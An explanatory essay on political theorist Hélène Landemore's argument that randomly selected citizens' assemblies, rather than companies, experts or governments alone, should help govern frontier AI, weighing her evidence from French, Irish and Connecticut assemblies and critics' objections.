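# Hélène Landemore on who should govern AI: citizens' assemblies, companies and experts

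## Landemore's case for rule by randomly selected citizens

Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale University who argues that ordinary people, drawn by lottery, should do much of the governing that elected politicians do now. In recent years she has applied that argument to artificial intelligence. She thinks citizens drawn by lottery, if need be from the whole world, should help make decisions about the most powerful AI systems, so that these decisions aren't left only to the companies that build the systems, technical experts or a handful of governments. Most of the evidence for her general theory comes from assemblies on climate, abortion, assisted dying and local taxes rather than AI.

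Besides her Yale post, she is a fellow at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute. Her profile at The Conversation also lists her as an adviser to OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program and to DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies. Her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) argued that many people govern better than a few, and *Open Democracy* (2020) sketched institutions based on that idea. *Politics Without Politicians*, which makes the case to general readers, was published by Allen Lane on 10 February 2026, though DemocracyNext gives the year as 2025. She also served on the committee that ran the French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life.

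### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who hear evidence, discuss it, and then make a recommendation or a decision. Organisers invite a very large number of residents at random, then draw again from those who accept, adjusting this second draw so that the group resembles the population in sex, region, income and other traits relevant to the question. Political theorists call this way of filling a public role "sortition". Members are paid. The French end-of-life convention paid them about 80 euros a day, and an assembly in Connecticut paid $1,200 in total.

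Then the members study the subject, usually over several weekends. The Connecticut Conference of Municipalities, an association of local governments, drew up a typical outline for its own assembly: experts give evidence, members discuss it in small groups, and together they draft recommendations. Facilitators guide the small groups, which then bring their proposals to the full assembly for a vote. The final report goes to whoever commissioned the assembly.

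Landemore defines deliberation strictly. She told Claudia Chwalisz, the head of DemocracyNext, in the interview *Politics Without Politicians* that everyone has to hear more or less the same arguments and be able to answer them. A website where a million people click on one another's opinions may be useful, but it is consultation, because it adds up their views without making anyone respond to them.

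An opinion poll is even less like a citizens' assembly. It also uses a random sample, but the respondents never meet and mostly answer without thinking the questions through. Members of a parliament do meet and argue, but they were elected and many hope to be re-elected. An expert panel knows the subject but isn't chosen to resemble the public. In an assembly, experts serve as witnesses. Landemore's motto, which she repeated to the Connecticut members according to CT Mirror's *It's tax-talk time* (2026), is "experts on tap, citizens on top".

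### What she has against elections

Landemore thinks modern democracy was badly designed from the start, whereas most of its critics think something has broken it. She told Chwalisz that the eighteenth century produced "a form of legitimate oligarchy based on popular consent", and that elections make it an oligarchy. A candidate has to want power, get noticed and find the money to campaign, so seats go disproportionately to people who are wealthy, educated or well connected, or who have a temperament that enjoys ruling. Voters have equal votes, but they choose among candidates from this narrow group. Aristotle had already classed elections as oligarchic.

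A lottery gives everybody the same chance of a seat without an electoral contest, so nobody owes their seat to a donor. Frequent rotation keeps a class of professional politicians from forming. Landemore also expects such a group to make better decisions, because its members have kinds of experience that elites lack.

In a lecture at Leiden University, *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators*, Landemore (2025) compared three ideals of democracy. In the "market" model, which she traces to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Anthony Downs, parties sell policies and citizens choose among them by voting every few years. Its attraction is that it works in a country of any size and requires very little of people. In the "forum" model, citizens exchange reasons, because each person's vote on taxes or immigration also affects everyone else. But millions of people cannot deliberate together,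 so in practice elected representatives deliberate formally while the public talks without deciding. In the "jury" model, a rotating sample of citizens both deliberates and decides. Landemore prefers this model but concedes that it may play down real ideological conflicts and that voters cannot remove the citizens who serve.

It is less clear how far she would take this. At Leiden she said she would choose the jury model if starting from scratch, but that existing democracies might do better to add empowered assemblies to elected parliaments, perhaps as a second chamber. In her book, published less than three months later, she writes that "electoral democracy is beyond repair". Nwanevu (2026) quotes that line in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a hostile review in *The Nation*, and objects that her plan would disempower voters as surely as it would politicians. The arithmetic partly supports this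 objection, since a lottery for 150 seats leaves nearly everyone in a large country without one. But Landemore's model in *Open Democracy* pairs the assembly with forms of direct democracy, so citizens outside it could still vote in some form.

### The record in France and Ireland

By Landemore's count, there had been close to 600 bodies of randomly selected citizens around the world by 2023, and her case relies on a few of them. The most ambitious was the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20, whose 150 members had to prepare legislative measures to cut emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. Landemore and her co-author Théophile Pénigaud argue that this promise effectively made the members legislators.

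Macron did not keep the promise. He had no constitutional power to make it, as Landemore herself told Democracy Technologies, a website on digital participation, and critics attacked the government for its lack of follow-up. Chwalisz thinks the critics exaggerated. She cites a paper by KNOCA, a network that studies climate assemblies, which tracked each recommendation over several years and found that the vast majority reached legislation in some form. Even a heavily diluted proposal could meet that standard.

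Landemore puts more weight on the polls. By her account, majorities of the French public supported 13 of the convention's 14 main proposals. The exception was a lower speed limit on highways, which was also the least popular proposal among the members. The members could have asked for a referendum but chose not to, because social media had persuaded them that they would lose. She calls this a missed opportunity. Perhaps it was, but a majority in a poll can disappear during a campaign. Chwalisz raised a related concern with her, that members spend months weighing a question on which other voters may give only a first reaction.

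Ireland is her answer to that, and it is better evidence because voters there made the final decision. Assemblies that began work in 2012 and 2016 set the agenda for referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters approved the reforms in 2015 and 2018. The economist Luigi Zingales, who interviewed her for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2023), drew a contrast with Brexit, where Britons chose between the status quo and "a dream". On abortion, the Irish assembly first worked out a proposal that a majority might accept. The Irish cases support using assemblies to prepare questions for voters. They are weaker support for replacing parliaments with assemblies, since politicians called the referendums and voters decided them.

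Landemore's own convention, on the end of life, advised on whether France should legalise assisted dying. All but one of its 185 initial members stayed to the end, through nine long weekends in four months. About 75 percent voted to allow euthanasia and assisted dying under conditions, and 92 percent approved the final report, including people who had lost on the main question. The minority had received half the speaking time and half the space in the report, and one of its leaders thanked the majority for that. The vote itself is less striking than the support for the report, because polls already showed that more than 80 percent of the French favoured giving people the option. The convention does suggest that people can lose a vote on a matter of life and death and still approve the common report.

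Officials were far more guarded this time. From the first weekend, they told members that the convention was one voice among many. When a member asked why they had less power than the climate convention, the president of the National Assembly replied that they had no legitimacy to decide. The government then proposed a law, but the bill avoided the words "assisted suicide", which the citizens had used, and departed from their recommendations on minors. Macron called the members back for another weekend to explain the differences. Landemore at first felt she was watching a "democratic regression" but came to believe that the convention had some influence, though it is hard to tell how much because public opinion was already so favourable.

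Zingales and his co-host Bethany McLean liked the idea but worried about who would really be in charge, since somebody chooses the experts, sets the agenda and hires the staff. Landemore had a decent reply on lobbying. She said that nobody can know in advance who will sit in an assembly, members have no campaigns to fund, terms had so far lasted nine months at most, and independent guarantors watch the proceedings. But the staff may stay on from one assembly to the next. Zingales gave the example of the psychologist the French convention kept on hand for distressed members. If the same psychologist served every assembly, he said, every vested interest would go through that person.

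### From advice to self-rule

Landemore had a similar worry. She told Chicago Booth Review that serving on the French committee made her feel "somewhat illegitimate". The committee gave up power as the weeks went by, and at the end it let the citizens decide how to choose the two who would speak before Macron. They asked for time to debate the method, then chose a lottery over picking their best speakers. A former member's later account troubled her more. The member wrote that the citizens had controlled so little that, when they could have written their own report, they left it to the facilitators because they did not trust one another.

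She now wants assemblies to have power over the outcome as well as their own proceedings. She told Chwalisz that purely advisory assemblies are too weak and let politicians look as if they are listening, which she calls "participation washing". Some bodies already have a little more power. Since 2018, for example, a council of 24 citizens in the German-speaking part of Belgium has been able to put questions on the regional parliament's agenda and convene up to three assemblies a year.

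Her example of a binding decision is Michigan, where a commission of 13 voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) drew the electoral maps after a popular campaign changed the state constitution. Politicians usually draw these maps themselves. The commission shows that ordinary citizens can hold legal power over a technical and bitterly partisan matter, though 13 people are too few to represent a state's population in much besides party.

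Landemore put her ideas into practice in Connecticut, where she designed the state's first citizens' assembly, on property taxes, and organised it with the state comptroller Sean Scanlon, the Conference of Municipalities and other academics. The fullest account is *A millionaires' tax instead of high property taxes?* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for such assemblies. The organisers sent 222,060 invitations, and 1,507 people were willing to serve. That is fewer than one in a hundred, which matters if the claim is that lotteries share power equally. Even if organisers adjust the draw for income or party, they cannot easily correct for who is willing to spend a summer on property tax.

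Even on the traits they tracked, the match was rough after people dropped out. A table in the Connecticut Conference of Municipalities' *CT Citizens' Assembly* (2026) compares the 103 members with the state:

| | Members (%) | Connecticut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57.3 | 46.4 |
| Republicans | 22.3 | 28.2 |
| Independents | 20.4 | 25.3 |
| Women | 58.3 | 51.5 |
| Suburban residents | 86.4 | 77.1 |
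| Income under $100,000 | 50.5 | 42.7 |

On 11 July 2026, 98 of the members met at Yale. The 17 organisers on the governance committee had agreed to give up their votes that day, and the members decided by 89 to 8, with one abstention, to run the assembly themselves. They drew seven people by lot to shape the agenda, with another seven to take over later. Any ten members could call for a vote of the whole assembly, and a recommendation needed a two-thirds majority. Landemore announced "the first self-governed citizens' assembly in the world". The blog Equality by Lot (2026), which reported her announcement, noted that a professional lead facilitator stayed on, so the members did not run everything. They also had not chosen the topic.

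The organisers had timed the report so that candidates in the November election would have to discuss property taxes, according to *Citizens' group pledges big ideas to reform CT property tax* (Phaneuf, 2026). Scanlon's later request that the assembly hold its proposals back until after the vote tested the members' independence. They refused, according to *Tax reform group to offer plan despite request to delay release* (Phaneuf, 2026).

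They published ten recommendations on 26 October, including highway tolls, an extra income tax of at least one percentage point on earnings above a million dollars, and full state funding of special education. Larkin (2026) reports in *Property Tax Citizens' Assembly calls for bringing back tolls* that they also wanted the state to share hotel and restaurant tax revenue. Democrats were overrepresented at 57 percent of the members, but with everyone voting they could not have reached two thirds for the tax on millionaires without other members' support.

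The state legislature does not have to act on the proposals. Scanlon has promised to seek a public hearing, and the regular session opens on 6 January 2027. Governor Ned Lamont welcomed the citizens' interest, while his spokesperson emphasized the competing interests that any reform would face. One member, Elliot Weller, doubted that all ten proposals would pass and said he would consider it a success if several did. Landemore wants a single body that both runs itself and makes decisions, which neither Connecticut nor Michigan has yet tried. Connecticut's assembly largely ran itself but had no power to decide, while Michigan's commission made decisions but was very small.

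### Her remarks on AI in talks and interviews on democracy

- Undated, after the French government sent its assisted-dying bill to parliament: she told Democracy Technologies that an AI tool for searching an assembly's records helps transparency but is not yet a tool for mass deliberation.
- 26 November 2025: in the Leiden lecture, Landemore named AI bots among the forces that can manipulate public debate.
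- First half of 2026: she told Chwalisz that people should experiment with AI agents that take over parts of deliberation, but should never hand over the whole of it.

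## Why she would not leave AI to companies or experts

Landemore's essays and interviews on AI since 2023 add up to an argument with five premises, though the numbering is not hers:

1. What AI is for, and what it must never do, are choices of value that affect everyone.
2. People deserve a say in choices that affect them this much.
3. Companies' incentives diverge from the common good, so companies should not make these choices for everyone else.
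4. Neither experts nor existing governments can replace the public's judgement.
5. Ordinary citizens judge well when they have evidence and time.

Landemore concludes that citizens chosen by lottery should take part in the most important decisions about AI. Someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and only want parliaments to regulate the companies more strictly, so her case for citizens' assemblies also needs premises 4 and 5.

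### Values, and who deserves a say (premises 1 and 2)

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore lists questions she would put to the public. What do people want AI to do for them, if anything? What should it never be allowed to do? Who should govern it, and by what principles? More research would not settle these questions, because two people can agree on every forecast about automation and still disagree about whether they want it.

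The premise gets weaker as decisions get more specific, because many disputes about AI are about facts rather than values. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that an AI system should not help someone build a biological weapon, but it is hard to find out whether a given system would.

Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. In the standard counterexample, given by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote. That choice is about her own life, though, whereas a company that releases a system capable of replacing workers or breaking into hospital computers imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, as a polluter does. We think people deserve a say about pollution, but they mostly get it through elected legislatures and the agencies these set up,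 so premise 2 on its own doesn't favour a lottery.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The first of his five objections is that the call rests on weak grounds, because it answers no real demand for legitimacy. That seems right for most software, since a company that trains a model to sort holiday photos isn't governing anybody. The objection is less convincing for frontier AI, because some of the people closest to it expect it to change society more than the Industrial Revolution did. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer eight sceptical arguments about democratizing AI, all of which they consider misconceptions.

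### Why not the companies (premise 3)

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. OpenAI was legally a non-profit devoted to the benefit of humanity, a status meant to keep commercial goals from overriding that purpose. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas asked why the board had failed so quickly. They took no position on whether firing Altman was right, but they objected that four people had made the decision and had explained it only by saying that he wasn't "candid". They argued that the process lacked "deliberative accountability", meaning that decision-makers have to give reasons for what they decide. They believed the board was easy to push aside partly because it lacked legitimacy.

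Legitimacy probably would not have saved the board. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A citizens' assembly would have given reasons and could have claimed to speak for the public, but the staff could still have left. Fried and Reiter, in a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, think instead that the crisis came from insulating directors too much from investors. On their view, handing power to citizens who have no money in the company might make such a crisis more likely.

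Landemore was blunter in her interview with Democracy Technologies. She called the companies' incentives "completely misaligned with the common good" and the idea of trusting them "kind of a joke". She thought the people involved in OpenAI's programme on democratic input meant well. But Meta had included about 6,000 users in its first consultation, and its later one on AI had only 1,500 people and a third of the money. She couldn't find out what would happen to the recommendations, even though she knew the organisers fairly well. It looked more and more to her like "a big PR push". She said a platform where people deliberate across cultures is a public good with little profit in it, so the public should somehow pay for it.

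Others have also raised the issue of who commissions the process. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* compares OpenAI's funding to an oil company funding the process that will regulate oil. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal grant that companies may improve accountability and transparency. But they argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to democratize global AI governance, an objection that holds even if everyone at the company is sincere.

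"Completely" is too strong, since companies do sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. Landemore needs to claim only that their interests diverge from the public's often enough that they shouldn't be judges in their own case. Even that claim is in some tension with her 2026 essay, where she asks the same companies to run a worldwide consultation because nobody else can reach so many people.

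Some critics share her distrust of the companies but doubt that assemblies are the remedy. Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* draws on the political scientist Hahrie Han, who sees democracy as also a matter of power and organised groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research for concentrating on temporary assemblies and neglecting the lasting publics that democracies depend on. A union, for example, can strike if a company breaks its word a year later, when an assembly has usually disbanded.

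### Giving small shareholders a vote

Landemore has also proposed using lotteries in corporate decisions. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast roughly 29 percent of the votes at a typical large American company, and they decide how to vote on behalf of the millions of savers whose money they invest. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) proposes that each fund draw an assembly of its investors by lottery to decide, or at least recommend, how the fund votes on environmental, social and political questions. An assembly of 150 people meeting for two weekends would cost about $1.1 million, compared with the $480 million a year that Vanguard earns from its funds tracking the S&P 500.

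They expect small investors to be more public-spirited than managers, because a saver with a few thousand dollars in the fund barely notices the loss when a company gives up some profit for the common good. The good done can therefore dominate the saver's decision. Shareholder resolutions of this kind don't bind the company, but funds can vote against directors who ignore them. After State Street began a campaign against boards with few women, 495 companies added at least one woman to their boards.

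The paper is about companies in general, and AI companies would be a hard case. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so no coalition of funds can outvote him. The lottery also favours people with more money in the fund, and investors are richer and older than voters. Someone who loses a job to AI and owns no shares would have no chance of a seat. The scheme could usefully make companies listen to more of their owners, but premise 2 is about everyone the technology affects.

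### Why not experts or governments (premise 4)

In May 2023 Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who agree on little else about AI, both urged Congress to create an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang noted that neither man had mentioned the public. They accepted that such an agency might be part of the solution and objected only to an "exclusively technocratic" approach.

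Landemore made the same complaint three years later about "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mention society only once, as a beneficiary. She has a similar problem with two widely read forecasts, "AI 2027" and "Europe 2031". In her reading, one treats the public as a population that elites must protect from catastrophe, and the other treats it as an audience to rally behind other people's plan.

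Landemore's deeper reason, which she took from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois in her Leiden lecture, is that a government needs more knowledge than any small group can have, so there is no "technocratic shortcut" to governing well. Excluding people means losing what only they know. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system makes mistakes, but an applicant it has rejected forty times knows things about it that the engineer does not.

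That argument supports listening to the public, which experts can do through surveys and hearings. Her case for putting citizens in charge depends on the distinction between values and technique, which is also behind her motto about experts on tap. Hart and colleagues give the example of animal welfare. Financial experts can estimate what humane slaughter would cost and scientists can estimate how much pain it would prevent, but neither group is better qualified to decide whether the cost is worth paying.

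The French climate convention shows how hard it is to separate value judgements from technical questions. Economists argued for a carbon tax because it was efficient, and the citizens rejected a national one as unfair to poorer people. Landemore and her co-authors treat this as a judgement for citizens to make. But a government can return the revenue in equal payments to every resident, which can leave poorer households better off. Whether a carbon tax is unfair therefore depends partly on its design, which economists know more about.

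Landemore objects to leaving global problems to governments because she thinks existing institutions are "too slow", too bureaucratic and co-opted by interests. Himmelreich thinks wider participation would duplicate existing structures. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The two proposals are partly compatible, since an AI agency could have a standing panel of citizens chosen by lottery. The remaining dispute is over who should prevail when the panel and the agency disagree.

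### Can citizens judge well? (premise 5)

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, has made the best-known case against her. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he defended "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Most voters know very little about politics, and he thinks this is rational, because a single vote almost never changes an election. One scheme he has considered is giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. He and Landemore set out their disagreement in their book *Debating Democracy* (2021).

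Much of Brennan's evidence concerns voters in mass elections. A member of a 150-person assembly has a real chance of changing the result, is given time and pay, and hears from witnesses. So his explanation of why voters are ignorant mostly doesn't apply to assembly members. His standard still applies, and someone has to show that a few weekends are enough for them to meet it.

Landemore's reply has two parts, discussion among people who think differently and then a majority vote. The classic argument for majorities is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

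P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The result is about 84 percent. If each person is right only 45 percent of the time, however, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. Larger groups make both effects stronger, so Condorcet's theorem helps Landemore only if people are more often right than wrong on the question in front of them, which is exactly what Brennan disputes.

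It also requires members' judgments to be independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Discussion breaks this assumption, because members hear the same witnesses and persuade one another. For example, an assembly's briefing might be sound four times out of five, leaving each member right 60 percent of the time, and misleading the fifth time, leaving each right only 35 percent of the time. The average member would still be right 55 percent of the time, but a majority of 101 would be right only about 78 percent of the time, and adding members could never raise that above 80 percent. Discussion can also make people better informed, which may more than make up for the loss. The example doesn't show which effect is larger, but it does show why it matters so much who picks the witnesses.

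To argue that discussion itself has benefits, Landemore relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose slogan is "diversity trumps ability". A simplified version of an example in Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how it works. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can improve a 25 to a 50 and a 75 to a 100, but she can't improve a 50. Ben can only improve a 50 to a 75. Averaged over all four starting points, Ann reaches 75 points and Ben about 69, so Ann is the better problem-solver. But if they start at 25, Ann and Ben together reach 100, while Ann alone, or even a hundred copies of her, would stop at 50.

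Landemore has called Hong and Page's result amazing, and says it means that a random group of people who think differently can do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the result is trivial. She pointed out that Hong and Page assume that every solver working alone sometimes fails, that all of them together always succeed, and that copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. These assumptions immediately imply that the whole pool beats copies of its best member. Real experts aren't copies of one another. Ten people painting a house would divide up the work instead of all painting the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm might.

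Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which ten randomly chosen algorithms beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this, but when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness explained the result. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019. Thompson's explanation might seem to support filling assemblies by lottery, but the simulation is a search for the highest number in a list, which is a poor model of politics whichever explanation is right. Romaniega proves a theorem in the same style, using assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity. He claims only that the choice of assumptions decides the outcome, not that his theorem applies to society.

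A more basic problem with Landemore's use of the theorem on AI is that Hong and Page assume everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same order. But Premise 1 is that people disagree about what AI is for. So the theorem could at most help with the technical side of a decision, where she already wants experts available to advise.

Landemore's argument doesn't require citizens to outperform experts at problem-solving if their task is to weigh goods and harms after hearing what experts know. The relevant evidence is then how assemblies have behaved, and she has become less theoretical on this point. She told Chwalisz that an assembly only becomes collectively intelligent once its members have formed bonds, because these make people willing to change their minds. That fits what she saw in France. But bonds also make members' judgements less independent, and they don't guarantee that members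 are right about AI.

### A test case: Claude Mythos Preview

A recent decision, which is not Landemore's own example, illustrates how far the split between values and technique can go. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

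Experts would have to say what the model can do that existing tools cannot, how soon attackers will have something similar, and how long it takes to repair the flaws it finds. They would not all agree. Epoch AI's "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the model helps in practice with finding them.

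Citizens could decide how much risk of attacks on hospitals or banks is acceptable in return for wider access. They could also decide who gets a head start. Large American companies, volunteers who maintain free software and foreign governments all have systems to protect, and engineers have no special training in deciding which of them should come first.

Citizens would learn about the risk from a summary, and whoever wrote it could make the risk sound more or less alarming by choosing whether to put "seven months ahead of trend" or "unclear practical gain" first. Members could normally ask to see the evidence, but here the most important evidence would include details of unrepaired flaws, and sharing those with 150 people would risk leaking them to attackers. A few members with security clearance could check the evidence for the rest, though the vetting would exclude some of the people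 the lottery had picked. Otherwise the assembly would have to trust experts, largely those at Anthropic, on the most important facts.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 suggests a narrower role for assemblies that avoids much of this. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. Assemblies would set out values and the limits of emergency action in advance, officials would respond within those limits, and assemblies would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. For Mythos, an assembly might have decided beforehand what level of danger justifies holding a model back and who should get early access. The review could wait until after the repairs, when there was less to keep secret. This is probably the best use of citizens in such a case, but they would have to write rules for abilities that no model has yet. If the rules are vague, the specialists who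 interpret them will still make many of the value choices.

Himmelreich would be sceptical even of this, because he thinks broad participation takes a lot of resources, which can itself cause injustice. He would rather improve the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions. But this would require a public body with power over the release of AI models, and in April 2026 the decision about release was Anthropic's.

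## Her plan for a worldwide public say on AI, and the problem of speed

Landemore published her first design for governing AI worldwide in June 2023, with Andrew Sorota, then a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. They wanted a global citizens' assembly commissioned by the United Nations, which they thought was the most likely source of legitimacy at the global level. The assembly would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write specific policies for their own political systems. Leaders in AI and in participatory democracy would help design and run the process, alongside former members of citizens' assemblies from richer and poorer countries.

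Their precedent was the European Commission's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with national panels and a multilingual website that drew 5 million visitors. No comparable sponsor came forward for a global assembly on AI. By August 2026 Landemore had concluded that no government was moving fast enough, or had the will or standing to hold one alone.

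### The plan of August 2026

Landemore would still prefer an in-person process in as many countries as possible, if there were a few years to spare. She doubts that there are, so her new plan reverses the order, starting with the companies' chatbots and ending with the global assembly. The goal is a global AI constitution, a public statement of what people want AI to do and never do. She credits the idea to Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the forecast "Europe 2031".

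| | Who takes part | What it produces | Time | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | Users of the big AI platforms, possibly hundreds of millions | A short interim draft, with results by region | Months | Discussion among participants; people who don't use chatbots |
| Live online deliberation | People talking to one another in real time, with AI facilitators | A fuller text that tests and corrects the draft | Longer than the consultation, but she gives no figure | A stated number of participants and a way of choosing them |
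| Assemblies and referendums | Members of local and national assemblies, voters, and finally a global assembly | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier ones | Several years | A mandate, public money and official standing |

The plan starts with the companies because they reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reported a billion for its assistant, and Google had more than 900 million for Gemini. Even if nobody used more than one, that would be about 2.9 billion people, a little over a third of humanity. Landemore concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative.

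Landemore is a theorist of lotteries, so it is odd that her plan starts with volunteers. A billion volunteers can give a worse picture of the public than a thousand people picked at random, if those who answer differ from those who don't. On AI they probably do differ. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 70 percent of those who didn't use AI at all worried about it displacing jobs, compared with 54 percent of those who used it at work every day. The companies could instead choose users by lottery, while someone else interviewed a random sample of non-users. Mass participation might still be worth having because people may care more about a text they helped to write.

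The final stage has one small global precedent. In autumn 2021, a group of NGOs and academics ran an online climate assembly with 100 people from around the world. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that its members included a Brazilian seamstress and an Afghan shepherd, and that teams on site had to help those who could not read or use a tablet. The assembly produced a statement for that year's UN climate summit. But it took an intense effort to involve 100 people, and her plan would add assemblies in every country.

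### Can it keep up with AI?

The obvious objection is that AI may change faster than assemblies can meet. The French end-of-life convention needed four months for one question in one country. Ireland took about three years from the start of its first assembly to the vote on same-sex marriage. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, largely because AI now does more of the work of building them. Assembly members who heard evidence in January could be voting in June on a technology that had already changed. Some mistakes also need a quick response. If a company loses control of a system, even an excellent recommendation two years later is worth very little. But an assembly that hurries gives up the time for study that made it better than a poll.

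Kornbluh wants Congress to write companies' duties into law and experts to set standards by a deadline, with default rules that take effect if the regulator misses it. Her plan does not include a citizens' assembly. One Senate proposal she describes gives agencies six months to publish their standards. That is quick, but Congress has to pass the law first.

Landemore proposes to deal with the speed problem by producing a rough draft within months and correcting it in the slower stages. If time runs short, "we would not be left with nothing". This works better for some questions than for others. People's views on whether a machine should decide who goes to prison probably don't change with every new model, so a draft on that could stay useful for years. A list of abilities too dangerous to release would go out of date much sooner.

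The draft could also be hard to replace. Once governments and campaigners cite it, later assemblies would be editing a text that already has defenders. Landemore sees this risk and wants the slower stages to take over before the draft "hardens into something unexamined". But if timelines are as short as those that make her want a quick draft, there will be no time for the slower stages, and only the chatbot consultation will take place.

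Other designs save time by assembling people before there is an emergency. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a standing council of 100 representative Americans, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing and choose among constitutions that others had drafted. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would have assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance, which also saves time. Neither design has to be global, which is much of why they look feasible.

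Landemore used to sound less hurried. In an interview from 2024 or earlier, she told Democracy Technologies that the most exciting use of AI was a global assembly with instant translation and virtual facilitators, "if we fast forward 70 years or so". The figure was probably offhand, since she also called deliberation across languages and cultures "absolutely feasible" and thought political will mattered more than technology. But she also wanted virtual spaces where governments could not spy on participants, which better language models don't provide.

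Her plan uses AI from the first day, which is harder to reconcile with her view of trust. She told Chwalisz in mid-2026 that the first sessions of the French climate convention had gone in circles, and that she had wondered why the members didn't just deliberate. She came to think they were getting to know and trust one another, and that using AI before this happens is "not going to be productive".

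### Is the first stage deliberation?

She could fairly answer that the chatbot consultation only collects views, so participants don't need to trust one another. But then the first stage isn't deliberation, which by the definition she gave Chwalisz requires that everyone hear more or less the same arguments and be able to respond. Someone typing to Gemini in Lagos cannot respond to someone typing to ChatGPT in Lyon. Landemore mostly respects the distinction between consultation and deliberation, and calls this stage a "consultation", though elsewhere in the essay she writes that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to "facilitate a global deliberation".

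The live online stage comes much closer. It is modelled on Meta's 2022 forum, which put people who spoke the same language into groups of 8 to 12, with AI as a very basic facilitator. Landemore had heard that many participants asked for each other's email addresses afterwards, which suggests that some of the bonding she values can happen online. Participants hear the others in their group but not the several hundred other groups, so organisers would have to give everyone the same briefing and pass the best arguments from group to group. If they used an AI system to pass on the arguments, it would also select which ones were best.

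### What the companies' trials showed

Landemore tells Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that his researchers "already proved the first tier can work". She is referring mainly to a 2023 experiment, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their behaviour. The researchers asked 1,002 Americans, matched to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, to help write an alternative. They had screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

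Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and ideas that the training could not implement. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with an email account does, so this principle, irrelevant in 2023, would now be worth debating, which is a small example of the speed problem.

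To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. They scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group g would agree with it:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g.

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". If 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.45. If 86 percent of both groups agree, it scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but describes it as a kind of majority rule, which isn't quite right, because the first statement has majority support and still fails. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds, so a religious minority making up 5 percent of each group could lose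 every time.

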